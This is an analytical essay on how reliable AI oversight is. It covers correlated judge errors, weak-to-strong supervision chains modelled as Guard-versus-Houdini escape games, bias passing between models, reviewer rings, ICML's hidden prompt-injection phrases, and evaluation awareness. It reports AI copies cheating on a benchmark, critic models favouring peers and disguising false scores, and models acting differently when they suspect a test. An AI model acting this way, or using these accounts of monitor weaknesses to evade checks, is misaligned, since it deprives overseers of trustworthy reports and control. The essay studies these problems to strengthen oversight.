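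*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a harder set, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The chance figures are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. This hardly matters to someone relying on an AI judge, because the judge misses a tempting mistake just as easily as an idiosyncratic one.

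Suppose a judge checks a worker's answers to four-option questions by solving each question itself, and gets 20% of the questions wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the worker's, it approves a wrong answer only when it chooses the same wrong option, which happens about 20% × 1/3 ≈ 7% of the time. Now suppose its overall accuracy is the same, but it fails half of the questions that the worker fails. When both fail, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The judge then approves 50% × 60% = 30% of the worker's wrong answers.

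Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even if they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. They warn that people will rely more on AI oversight just as models' errors become harder to spot and more alike. The models in both studies are now old, and almost all of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exam questions. The trend may well have continued, but research on newer models used as judges is a better guide to how much protection a second judge gives.

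### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad items, and an objection from either one is enough to stop an item. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad items (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they always fail on the same items, 10% get past both, so the second judge adds nothing.

The usual measure for cases in between is the phi coefficient, φ. For each item, a researcher writes 1 if a judge is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two judges' lists. If the judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the items and both miss a share b, then

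φ = (b − m₁m₂)/√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

When both judges miss the same share m, this rearranges to

b = m² + φm(1 − m).

With m = 10% and φ = 0.6, b is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so 64 of every 1,000 bad items get past both judges, instead of the 10 that a developer would expect from independent judges. The second judge catches only 36% of what the first one misses, instead of 90%.

A correlation of 0.6 between two judges' errors is high but realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how the two sentences in a pair relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) also measured correlations, among 21 judges of product data.

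A developer might try to solve the problem by choosing judges from different families. The table applies the correlations from these two studies to the two-judge example.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Bad items that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Different families, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, Kohli | 0.44 | 4.9% |
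| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| The pair in the example | 0.60 | 6.4% |

Using judges from different model families helps, but the result is still much closer to the same-family result than to independence. The benefit is larger in *SynthAVE*, perhaps because some of its judges differed only in their prompts. Both studies measured errors of every kind on labelling tasks, so the last column is only a rough guide to how often two judges would both miss, say, an agent's attempt to hide a mistake.

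Larger panels have the same problem. By the formula used earlier for groups of human raters, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* to about 2.6. Kohli's panel was at most 0.2 points more accurate than its best member, and it was clearly less accurate on two of the three sets of sentences. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in the main set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

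Hard items would make even unrelated judges fail together. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46. Human annotators were more independent, with ten people's labels worth between four and six independent votes. A human reviewer may well add more to a panel than another model would, although Kohli did not test mixed panels.

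Rising correlation between judges' misses doesn't necessarily let more bad items through. If two better judges each miss only 5% of bad items, with a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same item 3.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the best real pair in the table. A developer should therefore not choose a weaker judge just because it is different. But a developer who multiplies the two miss rates will expect only 0.25% of bad items to pass, and may wrongly cut back on other checks.

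### Whether to call this collusion

Collusion ordinarily requires at least two parties who coordinate against a third. In the peer-preservation experiments, one model acts on another's behalf and the peer offers nothing in return. Favouritism is a better word for this, because the critic is less like a bribed supervisor than an overseer who shares the agent's aims. A critic that disguises its false score or behaves well only under observation is also deceiving the principal, which is serious even without collusion.

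Hammond and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which requires cooperation but not intent. The strongest argument for using the term here is that critics did more for peers that had cooperated with them before, which looks a little like returning a favour. But they also protected peers they had reason to distrust. Better evidence of collusion would be two models that each falsified the other's evaluation and stopped when the other stopped.

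Self-preference, preference leakage and correlated errors are not collusion under either definition, because each judge would give the same verdict even if the other model had no information that the judge existed. Khullar and colleagues similarly think that when models judge their own work leniently, the causes are unlikely to be the same as those of deliberate collusion between scheming models, though the consequences for a monitor can be similar. Calling these problems collusion could lead a developer to search its judges' messages for signs of coordination. The developer would find none, and might then trust judges that still miss the same items.

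## Chains of weaker models supervising stronger ones

A developer can use a strong model to judge a weaker one, but it has no stronger model to judge its best one. One proposal is to use a chain of overseers. People check a weak model until they trust it, and it then supervises a slightly stronger model. If that model passes, it supervises an even stronger one, and so on up to a model that people couldn't have checked themselves. Each step, or rung, should be manageable because the overseer is only slightly weaker than the model it oversees.

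Each model in the middle of the chain must pass a check before it becomes an intermediate overseer. If one passes when it shouldn't, every later verdict depends on a compromised overseer.

### Versions of the proposal

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call such chains nested scalable oversight. They note that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the idea bootstrapping. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a related approach, recursive oversight. The developer trains AI assistants on an imperfect measure of good answers, such as human approval. The assistants help build a better measure, and the developer repeats the process with the new measure.

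In iterated amplification, summarized in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a person splits a hard task into parts that weak models can handle. The developer then trains the models to match what the person and the models achieved together, and the person repeats the process with the improved models. In recursive reward modelling, a weaker model helps a person give feedback to a stronger one. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) objects that this removes people from the process entirely after the first round. That seems too strong if a person still gives the feedback, but the person does depend more on the assisting model at each round.

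### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues wanted to put numbers on the chance that such a chain works. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They had models of different strengths play both roles against each other and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

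1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%, and a 400-point deficit lowers it to 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, g, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected three phases. Below some level g₁ a model is too weak to play at all, so its rating E stays at a floor, E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂ the rating rises in a straight line,

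E = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where α is the number of rating points gained per point of general ability. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as anyone can, and the rating stops rising. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game, in which players take turns to count up by one to four and whoever says "21" wins.

The main experiments used four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as models get stronger | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
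|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly killing them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

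The last column gives the chance of controlling a model that scores 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps. None of the figures is reassuring, including the much higher one for Debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The estimates are also rough. The strongest model in the experiments scored only 274 points more than the weakest, so the researchers had to extend their fitted lines to reach a 400-point gap. The models are now old (the best was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025), and they misbehaved only because they were prompted to. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the escape had worked, which is very different from a real escape.

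### Why several small steps can beat one large one

A chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one, which makes each step easier, but it also adds more chances to fail.

The formula is simplest if both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final model, and let A be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. With n equal steps, the Guard leads by A − D/n at each one, and Engels and colleagues' formula for the whole chain becomes

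p(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

Suppose D is 1,000 and A is 630. In a single step, the Guard trails by 370 points and wins 11% of the time. With two steps, it leads by 130 points at each, wins each one 68% of the time, and wins both 46% of the time. Six steps give the whole chain its highest success rate, 67%, with the Guard winning each step 94% of the time. A seventh step would lower the chain's success rate to 66%.

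No simple formula gives the best n in general, so Engels and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 20, but they could solve the extreme cases. As the Guard's lead A grows, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about 5.8 in this example. If A is zero, one step is best. A Guard with no advantage over an equal has less than a 50% chance of beating a stronger opponent, however small the step, and each extra step adds another contest with those odds.

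In the real games, the two roles improve at different speeds. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap, and Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for medium gaps, but one is best for larger gaps because stronger Houdinis overtake the Guards.

A developer would also have to repeat the process for later generations of models. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure is permanent, the chance of never having failed shrinks exponentially. Even if each chain worked 90% of the time, a developer would probably have failed at least once by the seventh chain.

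### When a rung stops working for the principal

The formula assumes that a model that loses as a Houdini at one step will be an honest Guard at the next. But catching a model's hidden flaw doesn't make the model trustworthy. The developer would have to retrain or replace it and then check whether that had worked, and the games don't test this process. The formula also assumes that the steps fail independently, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single steps and that real steps may depend on one another.

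An example, which is not from their paper, shows how much the assumption of honest rungs matters. If four rungs each succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If each rung also has a 5% chance of being compromised, and a compromised rung always fails the principal, each rung succeeds 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time and the chain succeeds 0.855⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. If people can guarantee that the first rung is honest, the chain's success rate rises to 56%. The 5% is arbitrary, because nobody has measured the real rate.

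Compromise also changes how long the chain should be. The table uses the earlier example, with D = 1,000 and A = 630, and shows p(n) multiplied by (1 − c)ⁿ, where c is the chance that any one rung is compromised.

| Rungs | No rung compromised | c = 5% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 61% | 52% | 44% |
| 4 | 65% | 53% | 43% |
| 5 | 67% | 52% | 39% |
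| 6 | 67% | 49% | 36% |

The best length falls from six rungs to four if c is 5%, and to three if it is 10%. Another rung is worth adding only if it multiplies an honest chain's success rate by more than 1/(1 − c), which is about 1.053 when c is 5%. A fourth rung multiplies it by 1.077, but a fifth by only 1.022. The example favors Guards, who with the same lead would succeed across a 400-point gap about 85% of the time, far more often than in any of the four games.

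If Guards get much better, the advice reverses, and a developer should prefer a short chain. Suppose Guards have a lead of 2,000 points, so that honest ones almost never lose. Without compromise, six rungs are still marginally better than one. With a 5% chance of compromise at each rung, one rung succeeds 95% of the time and six succeed only 73% of the time, because the extra rungs add almost nothing except more chances of compromise.

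Dependence between rungs could help or hurt. If each of four rungs succeeds 85.5% of the time, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 42% of the time (if no two rungs ever fail together) to 85.5% (if all four always fail together). Shared errors undermine a panel of judges because the second judge is supposed to catch what the first one missed, but the rungs of a chain don't back each other up in this way. An extra rung also doesn't discipline the one below it, as an added overseer can in a human hierarchy.

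Overseers later in the chain are unlikely to repair an earlier failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an AI agent typically accepts a flawed result from another agent as a starting point, where a human colleague might question it. Developers may add more AI overseers anyway because they are cheap. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), more computing power pushes the cost of AI verification towards zero and undercuts human checkers, while errors build up. The build-up is an assumption of the model, so the paper doesn't show how fast it would happen.

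### Biases that a judge passes upwards

If a compromised model in the chain helps train the next one, it may pass on its flaws. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) tested this with a harmless trait, a preference for a certain animal. A neutral model wrote several lists of numbers for each prompt, and a judge told that it loved the animal rated them. The researchers used these ratings to choose the list that the judge's instruction had made most likely as the better one and the list it had made least likely as the worse one. They then trained the neutral model on these choices. Its preference for the animal rose, although it had seen only numbers, and fell when the researchers swapped the labels.

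In some cases a second round of training made the effect stronger, which is worrying for a process that repeats. But the experiments used only three animals, and the effect was weak for one of them. They also isolated the bias by subtracting the scores that the same judge gave without the instruction, which ordinary training wouldn't do.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that help and gave the student the judge's full score. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two combinations failed a validity check. In 17 of the other 46, Kim and Choi established that the trait had passed to the student. The shifts were small, and in several of these combinations the student's actual choice of animal barely changed. When the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies did reach the student's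 answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a developer might reduce the risk by switching families at each step of the chain. But a company that builds its own chain will probably want to use its own models, which tend to be closely related. Both studies used small models, and the students were usually about as capable as their judges, so it is still unclear how readily a weak judge would pass a bias to a much stronger model.

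### Experiments with weak teachers

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weak model can at least teach a stronger one mathematics, and whether intermediate teachers help. They used five Qwen models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored each piece of text by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

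In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest teacher solved 39.8% of the test problems, but the largest student reached 77.7% after learning from it directly. This is encouraging, because the student clearly did much more than copy its teacher. Adding intermediate teachers did not help, although Burns and colleagues had earlier found that it could for chess puzzles. All eight chains produced lower scores than direct teaching by the smallest model, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The longest chain brought the largest student to 76.8%.

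The reported differences are small, from 0.5 to 2.7 points, and the researchers ran each set-up only once, so any single difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all eight comparisons going the same way. However, the experiment measured mathematical skill, which can improve without a model becoming more honest.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a more dramatic result for a single rung. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

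(student's score − teacher's score)/(best possible score − teacher's score).

A strong model trained by a weaker one scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, tasks it had not been designed for.

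When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This result is not conclusive, because Anthropic tested only one method and scored it in a simple way. The Claude copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but a weaker overseer might have missed the cheating and reported excellent progress.

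A chain will also face tasks unlike those on which people checked its first link. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed in this way, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisors. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This could limit the damage from one bad overseer, but they tested it against inaccurate supervisors, and a dishonest one might be accurate on everything except the cases it was trying to influence.

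### Can one score measure the ability to oversee?

Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which answers people enjoy reading. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some odd results among the weaker models in the counting game, but they consider the scores a reasonable overall measure of ability. Their method would also work with a better measure.

A deeper objection is that a language model may be superhuman at one task and fail at another that people find easy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls such abilities "spiky". Engels and colleagues partly allow for this by fitting separate lines for each game and each role, but even within one game, a rating is an average. Suppose hidden flaws come in ten equally common kinds, and a Guard catches every flaw of nine kinds and none of the tenth. It will win 90% of its games against an opponent that picks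 the kind of flaw at random, and none against one that has learned to use only the tenth kind. Similarly, paper mills didn't need most editors to be corrupt once they could choose their editor.

The Backdoor Code ratings also combine two skills, writing flaws that work and hiding them from Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing working flaws. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. The combined rating is good enough for predicting who wins today, but it may be misleading about future models, because a Houdini that already writes working flaws every time can't improve any further at that skill. The estimate for large gaps may be too pessimistic in that respect.

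Bao and colleagues found a similar problem with using a teacher's test score to predict how well it teaches. A partly trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 66.0%, slightly more than the 63.6% of a fully trained model half its size. But the same student scored 73.8% when taught by the larger model and 77.5% when taught by the smaller one. A formula that used both the teacher's size and its score predicted the student's score with the larger teacher to within 0.3 points. Measuring overseers may still be useful if each is described with two or three numbers, although nobody has shown which numbers would predict an overseer's honesty.

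### Guarantees and checkable reasons

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no chain of AI supervisors can provide a general guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the model it checks can inspect only part of that model's behaviour, so the model can evade it. An equally capable supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, which raises the same problem. This argument rules out a method that works for every possible system, but not a chain that usually works or a proof about one particular system. It is therefore compatible with Engels and colleagues' approach of estimating how often oversight works.

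Research on debate has produced more positive results. In recursive debate, two AI systems argue about a claim by breaking it into smaller ones until a person can judge one directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a serious weakness: a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the mistake. In its solution, one system, the prover, proposes the smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low. If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making the argument impossible to follow.

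*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers simpler rules and a stronger guarantee that the intended strategy is best for a debater whatever its opponent does. Both guarantees cover only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors in judging the smaller claims don't change the answer. They also depend on a human judge who gets those claims right, and they are mathematical results about idealized debaters.

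A less ambitious remedy is to let the principal check agents beyond the intermediate overseers. Tomašev and colleagues think it may be unreasonable, though, to expect a user to audit an agent many steps down a delegation chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Stopping is more useful for oversight, since liability has little effect unless someone behind the agent can pay.

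*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) suggests making each model in the chain pass on reasons that others can check. If an agent reports only that it has fixed a problem, anyone who receives the report must trust every overseer that relayed it. If the agent also records what it changed and why, anyone with access can examine the record, and a compromised overseer in the middle has less influence. This works only if no overseer can alter the record and someone can still understand it. Understanding it becomes harder as the models at the top of the chain become more capable than the people at the bottom.

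## Assigning work at random and re-checking verdicts

A principal rarely knows which of its overseers are compromised, but some safeguards work without that knowledge. The principal can assign work at random, so that nobody can count on reaching a friendly overseer. It can also test overseers with items whose correct verdict it already knows, or have someone re-check a sample of accepted items.

### Reviewer rings and a cap on every match

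Computer science conferences match large numbers of papers with reviewers all at once. Reviewers first bid on the papers they would like to review. Software combines the bids with signs of expertise, such as the reviewers' own publications, into a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper. It then finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who bids for a friend's paper and turns down everything else has a good chance of getting it.

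Reviewer rings, whose members arrange to review one another's papers favourably, exploit this. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a case at a conference of the ACM, a computing society, where authors and committee members had bid for one another's papers and pushed for them. A reviewer may also do a favour at one conference and have it returned at another, where the first conference's organisers can't see it. Two or three people who object to a line of research can also bid for every paper about it and write damaging reviews.

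Jecmen and colleagues propose capping the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, however the reviewer bids. Let S_rp be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and let F_rp be the probability that r gets p. The organisers choose a cap Q_rp for each pair, which might be 50% for most pairs and lower for people who have worked together. A computer then finds the probabilities that maximise the expected total similarity,

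Σ_r Σ_p S_rp F_rp,

within these limits:

- F_rp lies between 0 and Q_rp for every reviewer and paper.
- Each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than k, the most papers one reviewer may get.
- Each paper's probabilities add up to exactly ℓ, the number of reviewers it needs.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Computers solve even large ones quickly.

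Suppose two papers each need one of two reviewers. Reviewer A scores 0.9 on paper 1 and 0.5 on paper 2, while reviewer B scores 0.6 and 0.7. The best assignment gives paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B, for a total of 1.6, and the swap totals 1.1. If each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper is capped at 80%, the organisers use the best assignment 80% of the time and the swap otherwise, for an average total of 1.5. With a cap of 50%, they toss a coin and average 1.35, or 84% of the best total. The cap can't be lower than 50% here, because the two reviewers' chances of getting each paper must add up to 100%.

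The linear programme produces only probabilities, and drawing each match separately could leave a paper with no reviewer, so the algorithm changes several probabilities together. In the example with the 80% cap, it can raise the probabilities of the two best matches by 20 points and lower the other two by the same amount, or lower the best two by 80 points and raise the others by 80. Either change gives each paper exactly one reviewer. The algorithm picks the first change with probability 80/(20 + 80), so A still gets paper 1 80% of the time. At a real conference, it repeats these steps until every probability is 0 or 1.

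### What the cap costs and what it prevents

Jecmen and colleagues measured how much expertise random assignment loses, using data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Each paper got three reviewers, and no reviewer got more than six papers. When the chance of any match was capped at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity, which measures how well a paper's text matches a reviewer's past work. The computation took about 41 seconds. The loss is smaller than in the two-paper example because a large conference usually has several suitable reviewers for each paper. Since similarity doesn't measure review quality directly, a 9.2% loss doesn't mean that reviews get 9.2% worse.

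In another simulation, a dishonest reviewer bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer whose past work was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it with this strategy. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every reviewer's chance of getting the target paper to 50%. It slightly raised the chances of some poorly matched reviewers, because the capped method draws on more people for each paper, but their chances were low to begin with.

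In the opening example, producers of bad work steered half of 1,000 bad items to one compromised overseer, and 525 got through. If each steered item has a 50% chance of reaching that overseer, about 288 get through. Capping the chance at 10% lowers the number to 98, not far above the 52 expected under completely random assignment to a pool of 400 overseers. A principal can therefore get much of the benefit of random assignment while still taking expertise into account.

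The cap limits each reviewer separately, so a large ring can defeat it. If a paper needs three reviewers and six ring members each have a 50% chance of being assigned to it, the ring could fill all three places every time. Jecmen and colleagues therefore also consider limits on pairs of reviewers. They prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But the problem becomes easy if the organisers divide reviewers into separate groups, such as by university, and allow at most one reviewer from each group on a paper. On the ICLR data, this rule did not reduce similarity any further with random groups of 15, and reduced it by less than 1% with three groups of 811.

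But the organisers have to know which groups to separate. The members of the PLOS ONE cluster worked in four countries, so a rule based on universities or regions would probably not have kept them apart. Jecmen and colleagues also leave open what to do about reviewers who strike a deal after discovering that they have been assigned each other's papers. They could not measure how much manipulation the method prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were manipulating their bids.

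AI developers could use the same method with human raters. OpenAI's contractors pick their tasks from a dashboard, and random assignment would stop a rater from waiting for a particular kind of task. It would help less with AI judges that share blind spots.

### Testing overseers with known answers

A known-answer check is an item whose correct verdict the principal already knows, hidden among an overseer's ordinary work. These checks catch careless overseers efficiently. Suppose a developer gives each rater 20 known-answer comparisons and flags anyone who gets fewer than 15 right. A rater who clicks at random passes about 2% of the time, while an honest rater who is right 90% of the time fails about 1% of the time.

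A rater who is dishonest about only one subject will usually pass. In the earlier example, 1% of the comparisons concerned doses of medicine. If the developer draws its 20 checks at random from all subjects, there is an 82% chance that none concerns doses. If one does, the rater's wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, since honest raters average two in 20. The developer would need about 300 checks per rater to have a 95% chance of including at least one about doses. It could instead write 20 checks about doses, and a rater who always chose the worse answer would fail them all, but the developer would have to guess which subject to test.

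A bribed editor is even harder to catch this way, because an editor paid by a paper mill presumably knows which submissions are the mill's. If the publisher submits a fabricated paper as a test, the editor can reject it and build up a spotless record. To catch this editor, the publisher would have to make its test look like one of the mill's papers, which it could do only if it already knew a good deal about the arrangement.

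### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML, another machine learning conference, used a method similar to the known-answer check in 2026 to catch reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who helped to run the conference, describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers added hidden text to each paper's PDF, instructing any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000.

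Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers. If a review contained ten phrases from the list, the chance that they included both phrases chosen for its paper would be about 1 in 320 million. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the conference. A person also inspected every flagged review.

They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing under an arrangement tied to their own submissions. This penalty was severe by academic standards, and these reviewers had their own research at stake, which an impostor would not. ICML also removed from the reviewer pool 51 of the 506 who had used language models in more than half of their reviews.

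The true number of violations was almost certainly higher. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a language model and pasted in its answer. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and anyone who knew about it could remove the hidden text or rewrite the review. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always.

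The hidden phrases detect whether a reviewer used a language model, not whether the verdict is right, as an ordinary known-answer check would. The organisers explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews. The method would have passed a member of a reviewer ring who personally wrote a dishonest review, and flagged someone who used a language model to write a fair one. It also works only because language models follow instructions hidden in the papers they review, and dishonest authors can exploit the same weakness.

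### AI overseers that suspect a test

A known-answer check is much less useful if the overseer recognises it, and AI models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

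A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined test transcripts, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Both figures come from tests of the model's own conduct, and a model judging someone else's work may be less suspicious.

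The 96% suspicion rate would matter most if the model were less suspicious during real work. Suppose a dishonest judge misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects 96% of tests and 96% of real jobs, the tests will show its true rate of misbehaviour. If it suspects 96% of tests but only 20% of real jobs, it will be unsuspecting in 4% of tests and 80% of jobs, so the tests will understate its misbehaviour by a factor of 20. A developer therefore also needs to measure suspicion in ordinary use.

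Tests that use real material should be harder for an overseer to recognise. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Auditing real traffic has an advantage over using any planted item if the developer chooses what to audit only after the overseer has given its verdict, because nothing marks the audited items as tests when the overseer judges them.

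### How many accepted items to re-check

Suppose an overseer has passed b bad items and the principal re-checks a random share r of everything the overseer accepted. If a re-check always recognises a bad item, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^b.

If 10 of the accepted items are bad, re-checking 5% of acceptances gives a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. Re-checking 20%, the share that engineering colleges re-checked in Gujarat, raises the chance to 89%. The last two rows of the table use the retraction counts of the most prominent flagged editor at PLOS ONE and the Hindawi guest editor with the most retractions.

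| Bad items passed | 1% re-checked | 5% re-checked | 20% re-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 52 | 41% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 417 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Re-checking even 1% of verdicts would probably have exposed the Hindawi guest editor's papers, if the checkers were competent. It would do little against a paper mill that spreads its papers over hundreds of names.

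Re-checks are better at detecting a problem than at removing bad work. On average, re-checking 20% finds two of the 10 bad items and misses the other eight. After finding one, the principal can re-check everything else that overseer accepted. It shouldn't assume that the overseer is corrupt, though, because an honest overseer who received 200 bad items and missed 5% of them would also have passed 10. Identifying a compromised overseer requires comparing rates across overseers, as researchers did with retractions of papers handled by PLOS ONE's editors.

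The figures also depend on how good the re-checks are. In the earlier example of two AI judges with strongly correlated errors, the second judge caught only 36% of what the first one missed. If that judge did the re-checks, the chance of finding at least one of 10 bad items would fall from 40% to 17% at the lower rate, and from 89% to 53% at the higher one. Fewer re-checks by people or by a quite different model could work better.

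Choosing where to look can save effort. Suppose a journal has accepted 10,000 papers, that authors requested the editor for 500 of them, and that all 10 bad papers are among those 500. Re-checking a random 5% of all the papers takes 500 re-checks and has a 40% chance of finding at least one bad paper. Re-checking a random 20% of the requested group takes only 100 re-checks and has an 89% chance. But if the people submitting bad papers learn which group is being targeted and stop requesting editors, the targeted re-checks will find nothing. The principal should therefore spend part of its effort on a random sample of all the papers.

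Re-checking only acceptances won't reveal hostile reviewers who block good papers, so the principal would have to sample rejections too. Re-checking also can't find work that never reached an overseer. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that an exercise by METR and the research group Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, a claim METR has not evaluated.

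### Paying overseers to agree

Re-checks require someone whose verdict the principal trusts, and such people are usually scarce. Peer prediction methods are meant to work without them by rewarding overseers according to how their reports compare with those of other overseers. In the simplest version, an overseer earns a reward for agreeing with a colleague.

Suppose raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a careful rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time. Two careful raters agree on 82% of items. A rater who always picks the longer answer agrees with a careful one on only 58%, so raters earn more by being careful as long as everyone else is careful. But two raters who both pick the longer answer always agree, so they earn more than the careful pair without reading the answers.

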